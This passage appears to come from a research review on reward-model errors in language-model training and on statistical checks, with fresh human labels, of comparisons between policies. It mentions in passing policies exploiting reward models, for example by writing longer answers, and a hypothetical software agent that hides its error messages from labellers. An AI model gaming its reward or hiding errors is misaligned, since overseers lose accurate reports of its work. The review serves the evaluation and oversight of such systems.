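*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses the same formula for logits to classify reward errors by their effect on training. In its main example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy gives the best response 1 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 20 per cent, and each of 79 bad ones 1 per cent, its average reward is −0.62. Training on the true reward then raises the logit of the best response at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and that of the mediocre response at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284.

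The mediocre response gains probability so quickly that the probability of the best response falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, the policy's average reward is close to 0.8. The best response's reward is then only 0.2 above the average, and that response has a tiny probability, so training stalls.

If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, the average learned reward is −0.98 and only the best response scores above it. This error of 1.8 on a common response makes training faster, because probability moves directly to the best response.

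The same reasoning gives the other kinds of error:

| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: training can end at the bad response |
| A common bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best response | Harmful: training can stall at the bad response |
| A response other than the best has a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless: the response does not gain probability |
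| A response that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common mediocre response has a low score | Helpful: training can avoid a stall |

The paper proves that training on the learned reward stays close to training on the true reward if the wrongly scored responses are rare enough at the start. The longer the training, the rarer they must be. With errors of up to 2, response features of length 1, and a permitted total variation distance of 0.01 between the two policies, the wrongly scored responses must have a combined starting probability below about one in 2 million for one unit of training time. For two units, the limit is about one in 50 billion. Longer training can therefore turn a harmless error into over-optimisation.

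The benefit of a helpful error may also be modest. If the best response starts with a small probability p, the proof shows that reaching it after a stall takes at least about p^(−14/13) units of time, while the direct route takes at most about 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly. When p is one in a million, the ratio is about 3, ignoring constants. The real delay can be longer, since the time given for the stalled route is only a minimum.

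The theory covers a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and training steps that are calculated exactly. The proof that training stalls also assumes that the responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses do share features, making one more likely can also make the other more likely, and training may not stall.

An experiment that used fixed rules instead of a reward model supports the idea, with exceptions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the policy began by following one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one from the half-point reward, while it learned both from the stricter reward. In some other cases, the policy learned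 both from the half-point reward but not from the stricter one.

A reward model error that helps training can also reverse the ranking of finished policies. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, suppose policy A always gives the mediocre response, while policy B gives the best response 10 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise. Their true returns are 0.8 and −0.8. If the reward model scores the mediocre response at −1, their learned returns are −1 and −0.8, so B ranks higher even though it is much worse.

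### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong comparison as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a harm-aware accuracy that forgives some of them. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest r̂ among the losing responses < the larger of (r̂ of the winner) and (the policy's average r̂)

Suppose the policy's average learned reward is 0.5. A reward model that gives the winner 0.1 and the loser 0.3 orders them wrongly, but the comparison counts as correct because neither response would gain probability in training. If it gave the winner 0.6 and the loser 0.7, the comparison would count as wrong. The measure has a loophole, because a reward model that rates every test response below the policy's average gets a perfect score, however badly it orders them.

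The researchers compared this measure with ordinary accuracy by training four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and one each from OLMo and Qwen. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores varied widely, for a total of 156 runs. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward, both to measure the accuracy of the 13 reward models and to score the trained policies.

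For every language model, the rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation than ordinary accuracy, but it also stayed below 0.4. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to produce a gain closer to that of the best of the 13 than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving less weight to comparisons of responses that the policy rarely produces did not consistently help.

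These conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the researchers measured it on prompts used in training and against the same stand-in for the true reward that scored the results. Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 predicted the results markedly worse. The pattern was similar with other prompts, with another reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model as judge.

The low figures are consistent with the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found, because that figure came from picking responses, not from training. In their training results, including three terrible reward models changed the sign of the correlation, which shows how much it depends on the reward models studied. Razin and colleagues measured the gain after one pass, when reward models that improve the policy quickly have the greatest advantage, whereas Malik and colleagues chose the best checkpoint, which gives slower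 ones time to catch up.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out a judgement before they name the better response. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, in *R-Align*. Their accuracies were 74.7 and 74.1 per cent on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels, and equally close on two other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the language model Qwen3-8B. The learned reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy's average score on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

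The written judgements suggest why. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and one reply is kind and the other clinical. A reward model that picks the kind reply because it has bullet points agrees with the label, but training on its choices may teach a policy to use bullet points. Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, write a reference explanation for each label and check the reward models' explanations against it. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59.0 per cent of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40.0 per cent.

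They then scored seven reward models by the share of comparisons in which both the choice and the reason were right. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average result of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for this score, compared with 0.382 and 0.220 for ordinary accuracy.

Most of the evidence that scoring a reward model's reasons predicts policy quality much better than scoring only its labels comes from one model, RRM-32B, which was accurate but trained a bad policy. Without it, the correlations across the other six reward models on HelpSteer3 are 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy.

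In a more direct test, Lai and colleagues changed only how they trained the reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the resulting policy averaged 57.6 when they rewarded the reward model for correct choices alone, and 59.7 when they also required the right reason. With 14 billion parameters, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. Training the larger reward model on choices alone had raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of its correct choices with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent.

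In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw a policy exploit one such wrong reason. They trained the same policy with reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest scored 91.98 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and the largest scored 95.15. With the smallest, the policy raised its learned reward mainly by writing longer answers, and its results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, depended heavily on whether the scoring corrected for style. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy got the best ArenaHard results after that correction. Its accuracy on AIME25, a maths test, was also about 3 per cent higher, but its coding results barely changed.

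Here, the more accurate reward model did train the better policy, but it was also ten times the size, so the comparison can't show that a higher RewardBench score would have helped by itself. In Wang and colleagues' experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the model with the highest score didn't always lead to the best policy.

### Biases that favour one policy

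When a developer compares two policies on many prompts, most of the random error in the scores averages out, but any consistent bias remains. Suppose a reward model makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 and also adds 0.1 for every extra 100 words. Over 10,000 prompts, the random error in a policy's mean score shrinks to about 0.01. If one policy writes 200 more words per answer than the other, it still gets an undeserved lead of 0.2, however many prompts the developer uses. A benchmark that compares responses of similar length would not reveal this bias.

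Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such biases in five reward models, four of them close to the best available. To test for length bias, they used school maths questions with a wrong answer and a short right answer, each averaging under 200 words, and a long right answer of about 477 words. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but often chose the right answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the right answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Changing reward models could therefore reverse the ranking of two equally correct policies, one brief and one wordy.

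Other biases directly reward bad behaviour. When Fein and colleagues added an admission of uncertainty to right answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A policy that admits doubt could therefore score lower than one that is right less often but always sounds sure. The reward models also tended to favour answers the user had suggested. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models otherwise got right, they scored that answer highest between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

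Some of these biases are easy to reduce. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, took the difference, and removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. In best-of-64 sampling on new maths questions, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have kept the biased versions. The method worked less well on the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour correct answers that agreed with the user.

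Reward models can also favour the writing style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues calculated how much more likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the learned reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of some language models. If the correlation is 0.3 and the relationship is linear, responses one standard deviation closer to the favoured style score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. Some of that difference may reflect better responses, because the analysis doesn't control for quality.

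Malik and colleagues found a related bias when they compared the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This bonus does little harm during training if all the policy's responses share it, because each response is scored relative to the policy's own average, so the bonus cancels. The bonus remains when a developer compares policies from two different families. A reward model built from the same base model as one of the policies is therefore a poor choice for comparing them, though it may be a good choice for training the policy that shares its base model.

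## Fresh labels as a check on a policy comparison

A developer who suspects that a reward model overrates one policy relative to another can test the comparison with fresh labels. Both policies answer the same prompts, the reward model scores all the answers, and people judge the answers to a random sample of the prompts. The developer uses these judgments to estimate how much more the reward model overrates one policy than the other, then subtracts that amount from the gap between the policies' reward-model scores.

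### The corrected gap

For each prompt, let v̂ be the learned reward of policy π's answer minus that of policy μ's, and let v be the same difference according to the labels. Then

corrected gap = (mean of v̂ over N unlabelled prompts) + (mean of v − v̂ over n labelled prompts)

The first mean is the learned gap and the second is the correction. Suppose the learned gap is 0.05 in favour of π, but on the labelled prompts v̂ is 0.07 higher than v on average. The corrected gap is −0.02, so μ looks better. The estimate adds the average of v̂ once and subtracts it once, so it is unbiased even if the reward model is terrible.

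Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method from this idea. For a mean, their 95 per cent confidence interval is

corrected gap ± 1.96 · √(s²/n + ŝ²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of v − v̂ on the labelled prompts and ŝ that of v̂ on the unlabelled ones. Survey statisticians already used the same estimate of a mean, which they call the difference estimator. The interval requires that both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, and that nobody trained the reward model on the labels used for the check.

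People seldom label answers on the reward model's scale. With preference labels, the developer can set v to ½ when π's answer wins, −½ when it loses and 0 for a tie. The matching v̂ is the Bradley–Terry probability that π's answer wins, minus ½. A gap of 0.02 then means π wins 52 per cent of the time. Win rates don't measure how much better the winning answer is, so the policy that wins more often can have the lower mean reward.

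### A sample size

For two evenly matched policies without ties, the standard deviation of v is 0.5. To get an interval of ±0.02 from labels alone, the developer needs

1.96² × 0.5² / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 labelled prompts

If subtracting the learned difference lowers the standard deviation to 0.4, the number of labels needed falls to about 1,540. This assumes the developer knows the learned gap exactly, which removes the term ŝ²/N. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for a limited supply of scored prompts. With 10,000 scored prompts, including the labelled ones, the example needs about 1,680 labels.

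These numbers of labels give only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of exactly 0.02, because half the time the estimate falls below 0.02 and the interval then includes zero. Raising the chance to 80 per cent takes about 4,900 labels without the reward model and 3,140 with it.

A bad reward model can also make the estimate noisier. If v̂ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no correlation with v, subtracting it doubles the variance, and the developer needs 4,800 labels instead of 2,400. Multiplying v̂ by a coefficient λ in both parts of the formula fixes this. The best λ is the covariance of v and v̂ divided by the variance of v̂. This λ is zero when v̂ is uncorrelated with v, and it also corrects for the arbitrary scale of learned rewards. With this λ and plenty of scored prompts, the reward model reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between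 v and v̂. The drop in standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.4 corresponds to ρ = 0.6, or 36 per cent fewer labels.

### How many labels a judge can save

That 36 per cent is optimistic. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the saving in labels when estimating win rates between pairs of language models. Three off-the-shelf reward models and GPT-4 saved between 5.7 and 12.2 per cent of the labels on two public datasets. Fine-tuning a reward model on human comparisons of other language models raised its saving from 8.3 to 24.8 per cent, the best result.

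A newer judge doesn't seem to change the saving much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34 per cent of comparisons from the evaluation platform LMArena. If the two sides win equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ = 2 × 0.6834 − 1 = 0.37, which gives a saving of about 13 per cent.

Part of the problem is noise in the human labels. Suppose each labeller picks the generally preferred answer 82.7 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with experts and research reports. A judge that always picks the generally preferred answer then has ρ = 0.65 and saves 43 per cent. A judge could do better on those labels only by predicting individual labellers' mistakes.

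Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for judges that are no better than the policy they judge. They consider the average score of one policy whose answers are each right or wrong, and a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. Let b be the share of right answers and A the share of the judge's marks that are correct. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

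then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels, however many answers it marks. The result covers every unbiased estimator that uses a uniform random sample of labels and treats the scores as a black box.

A judge can often agree with the true labels and still not reduce the number of fresh labels needed. If a policy is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that marks every answer right is also correct 90 per cent of the time, but its marks don't help to predict which answers are wrong.

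The limit rises if the judge is better than the policy. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the policy, the prediction-powered estimator can make the labels worth up to 2/ε times as many, or four times as many when the judge makes half as many mistakes. In tests with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, this factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped a little.

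The table applies these savings to the example, assuming unlimited scored prompts.

| Reward model or judge | Share of labels saved | Labelled prompts for ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2,400 |
| Best off-the-shelf result of Zhou and colleagues | 12.2% | 2,110 |
| Their best fine-tuned reward model | 24.8% | 1,810 |
| Worked example | 36% | 1,540 |
| Limit of Dorner and colleagues | 50% | 1,200 |

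The theorem's limit does not apply when two policies are nearly tied, because b is then a win rate just above 0.5 and any useful judge has a higher A. The formula for ρ² still applies, though. With evenly matched policies and symmetric errors, a judge must agree with the labels more than 85 per cent of the time to save more than half of them. Judges are likely to reach that only on tasks where judging is much easier than answering, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

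### Why both policies need labels

Applying the same correction for a judge's errors to every policy fails when the errors depend on the policy, and they can do so systematically. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Policy A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and policy B gets the same 80 and 10 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because every question that a policy gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that this kind of judge reverses the whole ranking of policies that are strictly better than itself.

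Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the effect of a shared correction on real questions. On the biology part of the test MMLU-Pro, the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large is the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
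| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate prediction-powered corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. It divides by a measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. This measure was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate corrections put the better model ahead, but the interval still excluded the true lead of 4.8. A second judge gave a similar overestimate, so the cause may be an unlucky set of labelled questions.

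Another option is to reuse a correction only after testing it on each new policy. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a base policy's answers to fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into trusted scores. They then used a few trusted labels from each other policy to test whether the average remaining error was zero. The curve worked for three of the four other policies. It overrated the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, by 0.31, and the test detected the error. With trusted labels on 5 per cent of 4,961 prompts, the method ranked 99 per cent of policy pairs correctly. Confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people.

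Correcting for a known bias without trusted labels is even riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removes the effect of answer length from a judge's rankings. This helped on LLMBar, a dataset whose human labels don't favour length. On Nectar, where the reference ranking itself favours longer answers, the correction reduced the share of the top two answers found from 0.58 to 0.52. A developer needs trusted labels to know which case applies.

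### Choosing which answers to label

A uniform random sample uses many labels on prompts where the reward model already predicts people's labels well. Kim considers two equally large groups of prompts, one with a squared correlation of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The cheapest design labels 33 prompts in the first group and 61 in the second. But across the cases Kim tried, allocating labels this way saved at most 12.9 per cent compared with uniform sampling, and barely 2 per cent when the two groups differed only moderately.

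Developers with many policies can save more labels by concentrating them on the comparisons that are still undecided, but they then have to weight each label by the inverse of its probability of selection. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated 10,000 comparisons among ten language models, with most comparisons between models in the current top five. Without weights, the prediction-powered method's 90 per cent interval never contained the true gap for at least one pair of models. With weights, the interval for the worst pair contained it 88 per cent of the time.

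In a second simulation, the labels were enough to prove which model was best in 38 per cent of trials with uniform sampling and 52 per cent with targeted sampling. Adding an AI judge's predictions to targeted sampling raised the figure to 74 per cent. A reward model supplied the "human" preferences in both simulations, so real labellers may be harder to predict.

### Ranking policies with a learned simulator

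Ariq and Ahmad tested a similar check on world models in November 2026. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, one that runs and one that walks, using three algorithms, three random seeds and five checkpoints per run. They then trained a world model for each robot and used it to predict each policy's return. These predictions combine errors in movement and reward, so the experiment can't isolate reward errors or show how well a reward model trained on preference labels would do.

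The world models ranked the policies well, putting about 98 per cent of pairs in the right order for the runner and about 90 per cent for the walker. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.962 and 0.800 respectively.

To check a comparison, they ran both policies in the real environment from the same starting conditions and added the average correction to the predicted gap, as in the formula for prompts. Sharing the starting conditions should help if the world model makes similar errors for both policies, because those errors cancel. For example, if each policy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.71 if the errors were independent. That would halve the number of real runs needed for the same precision.

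The correlations were only 0.007 and 0.090, and sharing the starting conditions changed the standard deviation by less than 3 per cent. Two policies that start in the same position soon move differently and run into different errors. Pairing may work better for language models, because two answers to the same prompt have less room to diverge.

The method certified a decision only when the confidence intervals proved it, which was rare. With two or four checks per pair, it certified none. With eight, it certified 13.2 per cent of decisions for the runner and none for the walker. The intervals were extremely conservative because they had to hold for all pairs at once, for any stopping time, and for any distribution of errors within fixed limits. For eight policies and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the half-width after eight checks is about 1.6 times the largest possible error. It drops below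 the largest possible error after about 22 checks. Intervals based on the observed standard deviation would be narrower, but they are unreliable with so few runs.

The corrected estimates were still useful for picking a policy. For the walker, with two or four checks, choosing by corrected return lost less than a method that used only real runs. With eight checks, the latter did better.

### What the check misses

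Suppose one in 10,000 of π's answers is a disaster with a reward 500 points below normal. These answers lower π's return by 0.05, more than twice the gap of 0.02 in the example. But a sample of 1,540 prompts has an 86 per cent chance of containing none of them. In that case, the observed standard deviation doesn't reflect the disasters, and the confidence interval stays narrow. Finding no disasters in 1,540 answers only rules out rates above about one in 500, at 95 per cent confidence.

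A disastrous answer can go unnoticed in preference labels even when it is in the sample, because it counts as just one lost comparison. Developers can search for rare failures by labelling more of the answers with unusually high reward model scores, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This works for answers that the reward model badly overrates, but not for dangerous answers with ordinary scores.

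The check also applies only to the two policies that produced the answers, so a developer who continues training after a check needs new answers and new labels. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies for each robot a little further against the fixed world model. The average real return fell by 22.4 for the runner and 28.5 for the walker, while the predicted return fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One runner policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 as its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. Two or four checks detected none of the failures, and eight checks detected two thirds of the runner's failures and none of the walker's.

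Reusing old labels causes problems even without further training. If a developer compares 20 pairs of equally good policies using independent 95 per cent intervals, the chance of at least one false winner is 64 per cent. The developer can guard against this by using a higher confidence level for each interval, but this raises the number of labels needed per pair in the example from 1,540 to about 3,700.

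Errors that the labellers share are the hardest to find, because the correction moves the estimate towards whatever the labellers prefer. Suppose μ is better by 0.01, but labellers overrate π by 0.03 because its mistakes are harder to see. The corrected gap is then 0.02 in favour of π, on average. With 10,000 labels and a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval is about 0.012 to 0.028, which excludes zero and favours the wrong policy.

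Adding AI judges doesn't solve this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 language models with those of many people on three language-inference tasks, which involve judging how one statement relates to others. The models made so many of the same mistakes that the panel was worth only about two independent votes when answers were scored as right or wrong. At reproducing the spread of human answers, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most four people.

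To detect a shared fault, a developer needs labels from people who can see what the first labellers couldn't. If a software agent hides its error messages, for example, the new labellers need to inspect the installed program as well as the log. These labels cost more, but a few can be enough to reveal a large fault. Suppose the true gap between two policies is 0.2 lower than the gap measured with ordinary labels, and the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Inspecting about 50 prompts then gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
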